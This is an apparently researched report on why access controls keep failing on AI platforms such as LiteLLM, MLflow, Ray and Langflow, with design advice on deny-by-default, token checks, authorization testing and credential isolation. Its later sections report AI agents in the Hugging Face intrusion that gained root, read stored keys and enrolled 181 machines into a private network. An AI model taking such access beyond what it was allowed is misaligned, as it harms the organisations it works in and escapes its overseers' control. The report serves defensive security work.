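Honeypots record what attackers try, sometimes in detail. In one attack on Wiz's decoys, the intruders used LiteLLM's connection test to install a cryptocurrency miner, then returned a valid reply so that the test appeared to succeed. Other attackers took the master key from LiteLLM's memory, which requires some knowledge of its code. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* describes a campaign in which Amazon's decoys caught AI agents searching for provider keys. These records don't show how many real organisations lost keys.

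Evidence from victims is scarcer. Microsoft (2026) investigated a LiteLLM gateway that attackers had taken over and judged with high confidence that they probably got in through its exposed interface. It could only suggest candidates for the flaws they used: the connection test and its combination with Starlette. The ShadowRay campaigns and the intrusion at Hugging Face also had real victims.

By contrast, researchers found most of the escalation paths on Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's managed services in tests. Researchers also showed in tests that a LiteLLM feature lets an administrator obtain the machine's cloud credentials. The Hacker News reports that no source describes anyone using this feature against a real gateway.

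Honeypot data can't show that privilege escalation by existing users is rare, because honeypots attract strangers and have no employees with viewer accounts to misuse. On a real platform, a viewer who uses a job's service identity to read storage they shouldn't have access to produces log entries that look like the job's normal work. The available evidence therefore reveals authentication bypasses much better than privilege escalation by people who already have an account.

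### What share of the flaws are access failures?

No one seems to have published a breakdown of AI-platform CVEs by type of weakness. Censys's tally for Langflow comes closest. It lists 18 CVEs between 2024 and 2026, 14 of them with severity scores above 8.0, but doesn't sort them by cause.

Sorting these flaws by type would be difficult because their labels can leave out access control failures. ThaiCERT calls Langflow's CVE-2026-9198 a code injection flaw, but part of the problem was that attackers could exploit it without logging in. The flaw in LiteLLM's connection test is labelled "command injection", but LiteLLM's developers fixed it by adding a role check. A count based on these labels would attribute neither flaw to access control, and it would count MLflow's open job routes twice because they have two CVE numbers.

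## Why do the same failures keep recurring?

CVE labels rarely show why a flaw arose, but published accounts of individual incidents often do. These accounts support some of the usual explanations well and others hardly at all. No single cause fits every case, and some causes only make an existing faulty check more harmful or leave it in place for longer.

### New ways into existing software

Some of these failures may recur because researchers wrote the tools for a trusted laboratory network and companies later exposed them to the internet, but this does not explain all of them. It fits Ray, because Anyscale argued that a cluster belongs inside a controlled network. It roughly fits Bifrost, whose open default is tolerable on a laptop but not on a server. It does not fit OpenAI, Hugging Face or Google, which built their services for customers on the internet and still had access controls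 fail.

Failures may also recur because developers add a login to a system designed without one. Taken literally, the only clear example is Ray, which gained a login in 2025 but still gives everyone with the cluster's token the same rights.

In a broader version that fits more cases, developers add a new way into a system that already has a login, and the existing checks don't cover it. MLflow's developers moved routes to a second web framework before the login code could handle them. Open WebUI's normal login checked which application a token was for, but its token-exchange shortcut did not. LiteLLM accepted the made-up tokens because it supported a second kind of token, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) confirms.

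In all three products, the ordinary login worked, so testing it would not have revealed the problem. That may be why developers who know how to write a login check keep leaving one out.

### Defaults for a first try

There is unusually direct evidence that unsafe defaults cause failures, because researchers can count the servers that still use them, as Wiz did with LiteLLM's example key. MLflow's public password and Langflow's automatic login are similar defaults.

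Makers probably choose these settings so that newcomers can get started quickly, but few explain their choice. The closest to direct evidence of this motive is that LiteLLM's example key appears throughout its quickstart guides, according to Expert Insights. Anyscale gave a different reason for leaving out a login, saying it feared that one would create a false sense of security.

Defaults also can't explain missing role checks. LiteLLM users could make themselves administrators even if the operator had chosen a long random master key.

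### Products that run their users' programs

Running programs is part of the service on many AI platforms, whereas on most business software a user who runs a program on the server has plainly exceeded their rights. Developers of these AI platforms therefore have to decide which users may run programs, with what rights and on which machine. For example, Google let users with viewer access open a command window on a Ray cluster, and LiteLLM let any user start a program by testing a tool connection.

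The sandboxes meant to contain these programs can also fail. Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, reports two flaws in Amazon's software kit for AgentCore that could let attackers run commands in AI sandboxes and reach cloud credentials.

This cause better explains the severity of the failures than their frequency. AFFiNE's missing permission check exposed a document's edit history to colleagues, while Langflow's missing login check let a stranger take over the server.

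### Many credentials in one place

Storing many keys together increases what an attacker gains when a login check fails, though it doesn't cause the failure. It also gives attackers and researchers a good reason to focus on a product that does this.

LiteLLM's own developers had this problem in October 2026. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) summarises their account. In May they accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. They noticed and removed the file but did not cancel the key. In October an attacker used the key to get into the tool and found a token there that gave control of all of LiteLLM's code repositories on GitHub.

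The attacker then released a version of LiteLLM that stole its users' credentials. It was available for about two hours on the Python Package Index, the public site where developers get Python software, and Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon logins could access.

The key and the token were both valid, so no permission check had to fail. The developers' mistake was to leave an exposed key working for five months, and it was so damaging because everything else could be reached from that one key.

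### Disputes over who secures the system

Developers and customers often disagree about who is responsible for preventing an attack. LiteLLM's developers, for example, treat a missing master key as the operator's mistake. Such disagreements can delay a fix for years, though they rarely create the weakness. Ray's developers were still introducing a safer default more than three years after Bishop Fox's report.

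OpenAI, by contrast, fixed its sign-on flaw on the day Hacktron reported it. The comparison favours OpenAI somewhat, because a company that runs its own service can change it without waiting for thousands of operators to upgrade. OpenAI was also solely responsible for its own login.

### Fast releases and AI-written code

LiteLLM's developers release new versions quickly, and flaws have kept appearing. Version 1.83.0 was out by early April 2026 and 1.106 by early December, which means a new series about every eleven days if they skipped no numbers. OffSeq's entry for CVE-2026-145672 (2026) describes a flaw, published on December 6 with the maximum severity score of 10, that lets a caller read files without logging in and needed fixes in four release series.

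LiteLLM's advisories describe which check was missing but not why the developers missed it, so they don't show that haste was the cause. A slower project might have made the same mistakes and taken longer to correct them. Haste didn't cause Ray's missing login, since Anyscale considered adding one and decided against it.

There is even less evidence that AI-written code contributes to these failures. None of the published accounts of these incidents attributes the flaw to code that an AI wrote. AI coding tools may well produce routes without permission checks, but human programmers were leaving such gaps long before those tools existed. Telling the two causes apart would require tracing each flaw to the change that introduced it and finding out whether a person or an AI wrote it.

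### What the records support

The middle column of the table lists causes described by the maker, the victim or the researchers who studied the incident. The last column lists causes that fit the facts but that nobody involved has confirmed.

| Incident | Causes the record supports | Causes only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ray's open clusters | Trusted setting; unsafe default; running code; disputed responsibility | None |
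| MLflow's open routes | New way in | Fast releases |
| MLflow's default password | Unsafe default | Trusted setting |
| LiteLLM's example or missing key | Unsafe default; stored credentials; disputed responsibility | None |
| LiteLLM's made-up tokens | New way in; stored credentials | Fast releases |
| LiteLLM's missing role checks | Running code; stored credentials | Fast releases |
| LiteLLM's malicious release | Stored credentials | None |
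| Langflow's open routes and automatic login | Unsafe default; running code | Fast releases |
| Bifrost's tool registration | Trusted setting; unsafe default; running code; stored credentials | None |
| Open WebUI's token exchange | New way in | None |
| OpenAI's single sign-on | Stored credentials, in the form of connected accounts | None |
| Hugging Face's intrusion | Stored credentials | Trusted setting, since its workers had access suited to trusted files |
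| Ray on Vertex AI | Running code; disputed responsibility | None |
| Azure's pipeline scripts | Unsafe default; running code; disputed responsibility | None |

Stored credentials appear in seven of the fourteen records, and unsafe defaults and running code each appear in six. These counts don't measure how common each factor is, because LiteLLM accounts for four of the records and researchers chose which products to examine. It is more telling that fast releases, a popular explanation, appear only in the last column.

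### What practitioners say

Few researchers have asked the people who build on AI platforms why they make mistakes. Ben Amor, Abdellatif and Ghaleb (2025), in *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses*, did so for managed cloud services such as Azure's, Amazon's and Google's. They first catalogued 20 misuses from research papers, the providers' documentation and 87 open-source projects. They then invited 421 practitioners, at most five from any one organisation, to take a survey.

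Fifty people completed the survey between July and December 2024. About a third were machine-learning engineers and another third were data scientists. Forty-two percent had less than a year's experience of cloud computing. The survey listed possible reasons for the misuses, and people could choose more than one.

| Reason for misusing a service | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Poor understanding of what the service can do | 58% |
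| Lack of documentation | 50% |
| Little awareness of good practice | About 50% |
| Poor code review | 44% |
| Tight deadlines | 34% |
| Rapid changes to the services | 30% |

The 20 misuses, such as exceeding a provider's request limit or training a model for longer than necessary, affect cost, speed and quality. None involves access control, so the survey is only indirect evidence about security failures. It also covers customers, but software makers were responsible for most of the flaws in the table above.

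Still, the top answer fits some of the cloud cases. An administrator who doesn't know that a viewer can open a command window has misunderstood what the service can do. Better documentation would help, though some people left Ray clusters open despite Anyscale's warnings. Poor code review plausibly explains Langflow's missing login checks, since a reviewer could have seen that the routes lacked them.

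No respondent wrote in an answer, and the researchers take this as a sign that their list covered the main reasons. That seems optimistic with 50 respondents, since many people taking a long survey will tick the boxes without adding anything.

### How much is peculiar to AI?

Access control fails in ordinary web software too. OWASP (2025), which ranks the ten most serious risks to web applications, puts broken access control first, as it did in its previous edition. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one of the 40 weaknesses in that category, which now includes server-side request forgery. Misconfiguration rose from fifth to second. A new category in tenth place covers badly handled errors, including failing open. LiteLLM's missing role checks, Bifrost's open management interface and LiteLLM's made-up tokens would all fit on this list.

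The ranking draws on data from more than 2.8 million applications, but it mostly records what automated tests can detect. These tests can easily detect that a page has no login, but they can't recognize that a user shouldn't see a colleague's key unless someone has specified who owns the key. The true share of applications with broken access control could therefore be much higher. Nobody has tested a comparable sample of AI platforms, so we can't say whether they do worse than other software.

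Custom login code may be one reason the same failures recur. OWASP ranks authentication failures only seventh on its top 10 list and thinks that standard login frameworks have made them less common. But several of the AI platforms failed in login code that their own developers had written, including MLflow's middleware and LiteLLM's routine for MCP tokens. Jeff Williams, who created the OWASP list, says in longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list* that "everyone tries to craft their own authentication and access control mechanisms", partly because most applications have specialised needs. Broken access control has been on the list since its first edition in 2003.

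Access failures become possible when several people share a server, whatever the server is for. Machine-learning code itself doesn't seem to be the problem. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most frequent flaws in 854 machine-learning repositories were denial of service (making a program crash or stall), poor checking of input and buffer overflows (errors in handling memory). The repositories where flaws were most prominent include TensorFlow and NumPy, libraries that run inside other programs and have no user accounts.

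Most of the causes would therefore apply to any young infrastructure software. A new database or monitoring tool can also start on a trusted network, ship with open access by default, gain features faster than its login code can cover them and leave customers unsure who should protect it. Fast releases are common to most successful new software.

Running users' code and storing many credentials are only partly specific to AI. Build servers also run their users' programs, and Grzelak found the start-up script problem in Amazon's ordinary virtual machines years before finding it in SageMaker. AI platforms have the added problem that a model or dataset can contain a program even though it looks like data. A password vault may hold as many secrets as an LLM gateway, but its makers design it to protect them, whereas a gateway collects keys as a side effect of forwarding text. Assistants such as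 Codex similarly accumulate access through the accounts their users connect.

### Are people just finding more flaws?

A rival explanation is that AI platforms are no worse than before, but more people are examining them with better tools. The overall rise in reported vulnerabilities makes this plausible. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that one public tally had reached 97,664 new CVEs for 2026 by November 14, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's count had passed 100,000 the day before. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

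The same jump has occurred in mature software. Cyber Daily (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 76 security bugs in its Firefox browser in March 2026 and 423 in April, after it began searching the code with an Anthropic model. Nearly all of the extra bugs must have been there already, because one month of changes couldn't have introduced that many.

Changes in record-keeping also raise the totals. According to a forecast described in APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), the growth came from both AI-assisted discovery and wider cataloguing, and more recorded flaws need not mean more risk. The forecast was about 66,000 CVEs for the year, which the actual total had passed by September.

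AI models helped researchers make two of the best-known AI-platform findings. Shriki and a colleague at Wiz used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search LiteLLM for features that run user input. At Hacktron, rootxharsh and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect the image library on OpenAI's forum, and it found that the installed copy lacked some security fixes. They reached OpenAI's internal repository less than 72 hours after that discovery.

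In November 2026 the security firm Alt Security reported dozens of flaws in software built on MCP. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that its researchers started by hand and then used an AI testing tool called Peter, which took three days. One flaw let them bypass authentication checks in an Amazon MCP server and perform unauthorized operations in a test cloud account. Amazon confirmed the flaw in October and advised users to upgrade.

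Alt Security's co-founder Noa Hen said the flaws came mainly from how developers had implemented MCP and had little to do with the standard itself. Hen also blamed how quickly companies are adopting MCP. The first claim is based on the flaws the firm examined, but the second is Hen's opinion about an industry to which the firm sells security.

*Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) also supports this, reporting 253 confirmed flaws on 118 MCP servers. The 118 are only the affected servers, so the figures don't show what share of all MCP servers has such a flaw.

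More searching clearly explains much of the rise in recorded flaws, but it doesn't explain why the flaws existed or why so many are missing checks of the same few kinds. Some of the clearest examples also came before the 2026 surge. Bishop Fox reported Ray's missing login in 2023, and Horizon3.ai found a flaw in Langflow in 2025.

Attackers are also exploiting more vulnerabilities. Google counted 141 that were disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which makes the monthly rate about two-thirds higher (reported in Greig, 2026, *Google*). Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program and work out what a fix changed. Google's figures cover all software. For AI systems alone, The Next Web reports that VulnCheck had identified 28 exploited vulnerabilities by July and seen activity against ten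 of them.

VulnCheck's figures on AI-discovered flaws are more reassuring. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that, as of July, AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping attackers exploit them. But KIberblick's report puts the exploited share of all CVEs at a steady rate of about 1.4%. If that share holds, doubling the number of CVEs would also double the number exploited.

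Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it. AI can uncover more flaws than people can check and repair, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. Alt Security said that all five flaws it had made public had fixes, but that many of the dozens it had reported privately still had none.

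## How can a platform be designed so that a forgotten check does not open it?

Developers will keep forgetting checks, but a platform's designers can decide what happens when they do. In MLflow 3.9.0, a forgotten check left routes open to strangers. If the platform had denied access by default, the same mistake would have closed those routes to everyone, and the first person who tried to use one would have reported the problem. The practices that achieve this apply to any web software, so most of the guidance comes from general bodies such as OWASP, CISA and NIST, the US government's standards institute.

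### Why being careful is not enough

Suppose a platform has 150 routes, and its developers protect each one by hand and get it right 99% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that they protect all 150 is:

0.99^150 ≈ 0.22, or about 22%

On average, 1.5 routes would be open. Developers who forget only one check in a thousand still have a 14% chance of leaving at least one route open. To reduce that chance to 5%, they could forget only about one check in 2,900.

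These numbers are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured how often developers of AI platforms forget a check. Real mistakes also tend to cluster, as when one gap in MLflow's lookup function opened its job, trace and assistant routes together. If the average number of mistakes stays the same, clustering raises the chance of a release with no mistakes above 22%, but when mistakes do occur, they open more routes at once.

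With deny by default, the developers would still forget 1.5 rules on average, but each forgotten rule would leave a route that refuses everyone. The team would probably notice the mistake while testing the new function, before any customer had it.

### One enforcement point

Denying access by default works only if every request passes through the code that applies the rule, called an enforcement point. OWASP's *Access Control Architecture*, from an older edition of its security standard, requires a single mechanism for all requests "to avoid copy and paste or insecure alternative paths". MLflow's second web framework and LiteLLM's separate login routine for MCP were both alternative paths of this kind.

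On a server with two frameworks, the enforcement point has to sit in front of both. It can check each request against a table that lists every route and who may use it.

| What the server checks, in order | If the check fails | A flaw this would have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The table has an entry for this route | Refuse everyone | MLflow's open job and trace routes |
| The route is public, or the caller's token is valid | Refuse (code 401) | LiteLLM's made-up tokens |
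| The entry allows the caller's role | Refuse (code 403) | LiteLLM's configuration route |
| The caller has a right to this particular object | Refuse (code 403) | AFFiNE's document histories |

An entry should cover one address and one HTTP method, such as reading or deleting. A rule that covers only reading would leave deletion open at the same address. *Guidelines for the Secure Deployment of RESTful Web APIs*, a NIST draft (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2026), lists the lack of a filter for each method as a separate threat.

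The server should check the format of a request only after these four steps, because error messages can reveal information. NIST's *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (2025) recommends this order. MLflow's trace route checked the format too early, so a stranger who sent a malformed trace received an error about the format. NIST makes an exception for general protections, such as defences against floods of requests, which should come first so that they also protect the login system.

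Someone still has to fill in the table. NIST suggests that developers label each route with the permission it requires, and that the organisation refuse to deploy software with unlabelled routes. A server could also compare its routes with the table at start-up and stop if one is missing, so the developer would discover the omission within minutes. Labels show only that a route has a rule, and NIST warns that organisations need further controls to make sure the permissions are right.

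LiteLLM had a second login routine because it had to accept two kinds of token. NIST's solution is to translate every kind of credential into one standard form at the edge of the system, so that the code behind it handles only that form. The translator would let a GitHub token through only after confirming whose it was, and it could not translate a made-up token. But a translator that handles many people's credentials can itself become a confused deputy, so NIST advises checking it more strictly or splitting it into several translators that each hold a single credential.

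A separate gateway can apply these checks only to requests that pass through it. If a colleague's machine can reach the service behind the gateway directly, its requests aren't checked. NIST prefers an enforcement point next to each service, with shared rules, because callers can bypass one at the edge of the network.

### A short list of public routes

Under deny by default, developers list the routes that must work without a login, and the server protects everything else. MLflow's developers had instead listed the routes to protect. According to ZeroPath, their fix in version 3.10.0 "adds specific validators for the trace ingestion and job APIs". This protects the known routes but leaves the default unchanged.

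Many web frameworks make it easy to deny access by default. dipsylala's *CWE 284*, a short guide for programmers, gives one-line examples for three of them, but each example only requires a login. That would have stopped strangers on MLflow and Langflow, but it wouldn't have protected LiteLLM's configuration route, which already required a login and was open to every logged-in user. If a route has no rule about which roles may use it, it should refuse logged-in users too.

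The guide's list of public paths also includes everything under "/public/". This is convenient, but any route a developer later adds there is open from the start, so listing exact addresses is safer.

Routes that serve files need the same access checks as other routes. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* advises developers to put images and other stored files under the same access control where they can, and notes that people often overlook them. A public route still needs limits on what a caller can request, as Langflow's profile pictures showed.

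OWASP also advises developers to set the default themselves even if their framework already denies access by default, because a later version may behave differently.

### Login code that fails closed

Login code can refuse access by default and allow it only when every check has succeeded, so that an unexpected error leaves access refused. LiteLLM's MCP routine instead turned a refusal into an empty identity and continued.

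OWASP says failed access checks are normal on a secure system, so developers should plan for them, handle them all in one place and test the code that handles them. Under its *Enforce Access Controls Checklist*, an application should also deny all access if it can't read its security settings at start-up. Ray follows this rule when it can't read a token file that an operator has named.

A request with no user attached is dangerous because the rest of the program may treat the empty identity like any other. Developers may allow these requests for jobs that run overnight on many people's data. NIST recommends giving such a job a service account that the program treats as a user, with its own permissions. If every legitimate request has a user, the program can treat a missing user as an error.

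### Checking the whole token

The server also has to check the token's issuer, signature, audience, expiry and subject. Microsoft tells developers who accept its tokens to verify the audience first. It also tells them to check that the token comes from the customer organisation whose data the caller wants, and that the application using the token is authorised. Open WebUI 0.11.0 added the application check with its list of trusted applications.

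Microsoft also has a simpler rule, which is that only the service an access token is intended for should validate it. Following this rule would have prevented Open WebUI's shortcut of accepting tokens intended for another company's service as proof of who was logging in.

NIST's guidelines rule out unsigned tokens as well. A common token format allows tokens to be marked as unsigned, and a carelessly written server may accept them. The guidelines also recommend short expiry times and regular replacement of signing keys. The advice is still changing, and in August 2026 *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026) proposed a replacement for the internet's existing guidance on this format.

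Standard login software can perform most of these checks, but only if someone configures the issuer and audience it should expect. A platform that fails closed would not start without those settings.

### Role and ownership checks beside the data

The enforcement point can get Maya's role from her token, but it needs the database to determine who owns virtual key 17. Developers can build the ownership check into the database lookup. The program then searches for key 17 only among the keys that Maya may delete, instead of fetching the key and checking its owner afterwards. If the key belongs to a colleague, the lookup finds nothing. Developers can also write every function that reads the database so that it can't run without the caller's identity. If a developer then forgets the ownership check, the function fails instead of leaking data.

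Sometimes the user doesn't need to send an identifier. OWASP gives the example of account details, which a server can look up from the login alone. Long random identifiers make guessing harder, but OWASP doesn't accept them as a substitute for an access check.

OWASP now prefers rules about relationships, such as "the person who created this key may delete it", to rules about roles, because roles express ownership poorly. Under its older standard, administrators still assign permissions through roles, but the program checks the user's right to the specific function or item. The older approach seems to suit AI platforms better, since an administrator needs broad rights over other people's keys.

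A user may have a right to an object without having a right to everything in it. NIST calls a failure to enforce this limit insufficient authorization, as distinct from a missing check or a check of the wrong person, permission or object. LiteLLM's password hashes are an example, because users were entitled to see some account records but not the hashes inside them. NIST recommends labelling each field with the permission it requires, so that shared code can remove fields the user may not see from every response. Developers could use the same labels to reject requests in which users try to change their own role.

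All of these checks have to run on the server, not in the browser.

### A first start that creates its own secret

When an operator starts a platform for the first time, the platform can generate a long random password or token and show it only to that operator. If the operator supplies a secret instead, the platform can compare it with the examples in its documentation and refuse to start if it matches one.

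LiteLLM's developers could make it reject "sk-1234" as a master key with very little code. But most of the gateways that Wiz found open had no master key at all, so LiteLLM would also have to refuse to start without one.

CISA's *How Software Manufacturers Can Protect Customers by Eliminating Default Passwords* (2023) suggests giving each copy of a product its own setup password, or using one that stops working once setup is complete. It also suggests requiring physical access for the first setup, which suits factory equipment better than a server in a data centre. A page that lets the first visitor choose the administrator's password is a poor alternative on a public server, because that visitor may be a stranger.

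MeriTalk's *CISA Tells Manufacturers to Eliminate Default Passwords* quotes CISA's argument that years of evidence count against relying on thousands of customers to change default passwords, even if they are able to. CISA was responding to attacks on industrial controllers that shipped with a widely known four-digit password. The Ray clusters that users left open despite Anyscale's warnings also support CISA's argument.

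CISA and the FBI later published *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024), a list to which they added hard-coded credentials in January 2025. The list is not binding, and SecurityWeek describes it as aimed at makers of software for critical infrastructure, so the maker of an experiment tracker can ignore it.

Ray is the best example among the platforms covered here, because its new defaults either create a token or stop the cluster from starting without one. Leaving the login off is unsafe even when a program accepts connections only from its own machine, as the browser attack on Ray showed, and a generated token adds almost no work for the developer.

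### Testing every route with every role

OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* attributes most authorization problems to features that developers add or change in later releases without working out the effect on permissions. It recommends recording who may do what in a table called an authorization matrix, and automatically testing every entry before each release. Part of such a table for an LLM gateway might look like this:

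| Action | No login | Viewer | User | Team manager | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the login page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| List virtual keys | No | All | Own | Team's | All |
| Delete a virtual key | No | No | Own | Team's | All |
| Test a tool connection | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Change the configuration | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The program first calls every route without credentials, and any route that isn't on the public list should refuse the call. It then logs in with each role and calls every route again. If each route performs one action, a platform with 150 routes and 4 roles needs 150 calls without credentials and 600 with them, which a computer can make in minutes. The test should preferably run on a disposable copy of the platform, since some of the calls delete things.

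OWASP's sample program covers four actions and three kinds of caller. It reports an error if the server allows something the table forbids, or if the response is neither the expected acceptance nor the expected refusal. The second rule is useful because a "not found" error can hide a missing check. The server may have looked for the object before checking who requested it.

The sample takes its list of actions from the table, so it never calls a route that someone forgot to add. MLflow's lookup function had the same problem. The program should instead get its list from the running server and report any route missing from the table. NIST recommends a similar comparison between an organisation's documented routes and the traffic its servers receive.

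Calling every route with a made-up token is also worthwhile and brings the total to 900. The code that Shriki published shows that the faulty branch in LiteLLM's MCP routine ran only when a request carried a login header, so a call with no credentials would not have reached it.

### What the tests miss

A test with one account per role can't find an ownership error. In the table above, "Own" means that users can delete only their own keys, so the test needs two users, each with a key, and one must try to delete the other's. If 60 of the 150 routes take an object's identifier, this adds only 60 calls for ordinary users. Creating the objects and deciding who should have access to them is harder, particularly when team members share them. NVISO's *Integrating Abuse Case Scenarios to Improve Authorization Testing* (2025) reports that professional testers tend to overlook these flaws too, because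 finding them takes manual work.

The tests also miss routes added after they run. A LiteLLM administrator can add routes that forward requests elsewhere, and a plug-in can add others. An enforcement point covers these routes if requests to them pass through it, which is a reason not to rely on tests alone.

Optional features cause a similar problem. Open WebUI's token exchange was off by default, so a test of a standard installation would not have covered it. Developers of a large product cannot test every combination of settings, but they can at least test each feature that adds a way to log in.

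Finally, the table itself may be wrong. Google deliberately gave viewers the permission that led to a command window on Ray clusters, so a test based on Google's own rules would have passed. OWASP considers automated tests good at catching the "low-hanging fruit" but no substitute for a skilled person trying to break in.

### Costs and objections

Secure defaults make a product slightly harder to try, and a newcomer who has to copy a token before seeing anything may choose a rival. This is a fair concern for open-source projects that compete for users. However, a platform can create the token and pass it to its own programs automatically, as Ray does for local clusters, so the newcomer may never notice it.

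Deny by default is harder to add to an existing product than to a new one, because it can break scripts that depend on routes nobody knew were open. Developers can begin by recording which requests the new rules would refuse, fix whatever would block the legitimate ones, and then enforce the rules. Ray's developers spread their change over several releases for much the same reason. The platform stays open during a gradual change, so it makes sense to start by closing the routes that can run code.

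The most serious objection to a single enforcement point is that it is a single point of failure. If it stops working, nobody can use the platform, and if it has a flaw, everything behind it may be exposed. For example, attackers combined the flaw in the Starlette library with LiteLLM's connection test so that they did not need a key.

Operators can address the first half of the problem by running several copies of the enforcement point. The second half can't be fully removed, but one piece of code is much easier to review than 150 separate checks, and a flaw in it needs only one repair. OWASP also advises against relying on any single control. An ownership check in the database lookup still works when the enforcement point lets the wrong request through, unless the attacker has also taken on someone else's identity.

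A more common risk is that developers gradually weaken the default by adding exceptions. When a new function fails with "access denied" the day before a release, the quickest fix is to add it to the public list. A project can require a second person to approve any change to that list, but this is practical only if the list is short.

### Has anyone measured the effect?

No published study seems to have measured how much any of these practices reduces access failures, on AI platforms or elsewhere. The closest evidence is a remark in OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) that standard login frameworks appear to be making authentication failures less common. OWASP gives no figure, and the remark is about login, not checks on roles or ownership.

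OWASP's data cannot easily show whether deny by default reduces the number of routes left open. OWASP counts applications with at least one instance of a weakness, so an application with one missing check counts the same as one with 4,000. If a team moved to deny by default and cut its open routes from twenty to one, the data would not show the improvement.

The case for these practices therefore rests on reasoning and individual flaws. It is strong for deny by default, because MLflow's code shows that this default would have refused the stranger. It is weaker for tests, because nobody knows how many of LiteLLM's missing role checks would have been caught before release by testing against a table of roles.

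Researchers could measure the effect of changing a default in Ray, because they have counted open Ray clusters for years and know when the developers made the change. If a smaller share of reachable clusters accepts jobs from strangers on version 2.61 or later than on earlier versions, the new default is the most likely reason, although operators who upgrade promptly may also be more careful in other ways.

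## How can a platform limit the damage from a stolen account or a hijacked job?

Even a platform that denies access by default will sometimes let in the wrong person or run a hostile file. The harm then depends on what the account or job can reach. As with Tom's viewer role, an intruder gains the rights of each identity within reach, then looks for more identities to reach with those rights. A platform can limit the damage by blocking routes from one identity to the next. The methods are old, and after the Hugging Face intrusion, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concluded that "the AI angle doesn't change the fix."

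### One upload, before and after

Suppose a small model hub stores 40,000 private datasets and has one conversion worker, a program that opens each uploaded dataset and produces a preview. An intruder uploads a malicious dataset and uses it to take control of the worker.

| What the intruder reaches before | Practice that removes the link | What the intruder reaches after |
|---|---|---|
| All 40,000 datasets, through the worker's service identity | A separate identity for each job, on a worker used once | The dataset they uploaded |
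| The hub's database, with a password stored in the worker | No stored secrets in the worker | No password |
| The machine's credentials, from the metadata service | No access to the metadata service from the worker | No credentials |
| Root on the machine, by starting a privileged workload | A cluster rule that rejects such workloads | A refusal |
| The key that signs users' tokens | A signing service that never reveals the key | At most, signatures that the service records |
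| A second cluster, through a shared administrator's credential | A different credential for each cluster | The first cluster only |

If every practice is in place, the one in the first row stops the intruder. The later rows still matter because someone may reopen access to the metadata service to repair a broken job and forget to close it. The last column shows what each practice achieves when the ones above it have failed.

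### A separate identity for each job

Before a conversion starts, the hub's scheduler can create a token that lets the worker read one dataset and write one preview. The token expires a few minutes later.

This works only if the hub also destroys the worker after each job. If one worker handled 200 private datasets an hour, an intruder who controlled it for 13 hours would receive enough tokens to open 2,600 datasets, even though each token was properly limited.

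Separate containers don't help much if the programs inside them share a login. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) makes this point about OpenAI's test environment for agents. Each agent had its own container, but many used the same credential for Artifactory, a store of software packages, so Artifactory could not distinguish between them. Once one agent had used the shared credential to gain administrator access, the containers no longer separated the agents. A shared login also makes an investigation harder, because the store's records show the same name for every job.

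The same applies to the dedicated accounts that Google recommended to Agent Engine customers after Unit 42's report. If ten agents share one account, each can access everything the other nine need.

### Keeping lasting keys away from jobs

The agents broke into only one database at Hugging Face. Its password had no expiry date and was stored in an environment variable. According to Delinea's *Every credential was a read*, the agents logged in six minutes after gaining root on the machine. Environment variables are a poor place for secrets because, as Hatagale notes, every program that a worker starts inherits them. Even a tool that only resizes images would receive the database password.

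Short expiry times help most when a thief is slow to use a stolen credential. The master key that LiteLLM's developers accidentally published in May still worked in October, but a key with a one-hour life would have expired the same day. A one-hour password would not have stopped an intruder who needed six minutes. Code that stays on the worker can also request a new credential when the old one expires, so the credential's rights have to be narrow too.

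Tailscale, which supplies the private network that the agents joined, describes two ways to avoid handing out lasting keys. In the first, an operator stores a long-lived credential once in a vault, which never releases it but issues short-lived credentials based on it. In the second, a program sends its requests through a proxy that adds the credential, so the program never holds it.

Tailscale sells such a proxy and argues that it would have kept the agents from reading the 136 keys they found in one place. That is plausible, but an intruder can still send requests through the proxy while they control the worker. The proxy also becomes a target. An LLM gateway is one such proxy, and LiteLLM's flaws exposed the keys it was supposed to keep from users. Tailscale recommends a hardened proxy that only receives a request, inserts a credential and passes it on, so less can go wrong. NIST's advice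 to split a program that handles many people's credentials also applies.

One of the 136 keys could add machines to Hugging Face's private network. Because it was reusable, the agents were able to enroll 181 machines with it, when a single-use key would have limited them to one.

An operator can also tie a key to a security chip in one machine, so that a copy doesn't work anywhere else. Tailscale offers this for its own keys but turned it off by default on Linux and Windows after it caused problems on some users' hardware.

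### Closing the ways out of a worker

On Amazon's machines, an operator can limit how many network steps a reply from the metadata service may travel. A limit of one normally keeps the reply from reaching containers, while programs running directly on the machine still receive it. Hatagale recommends setting the limit to one and testing it from a throwaway container. The limit does not protect containers that share the machine's network connection.

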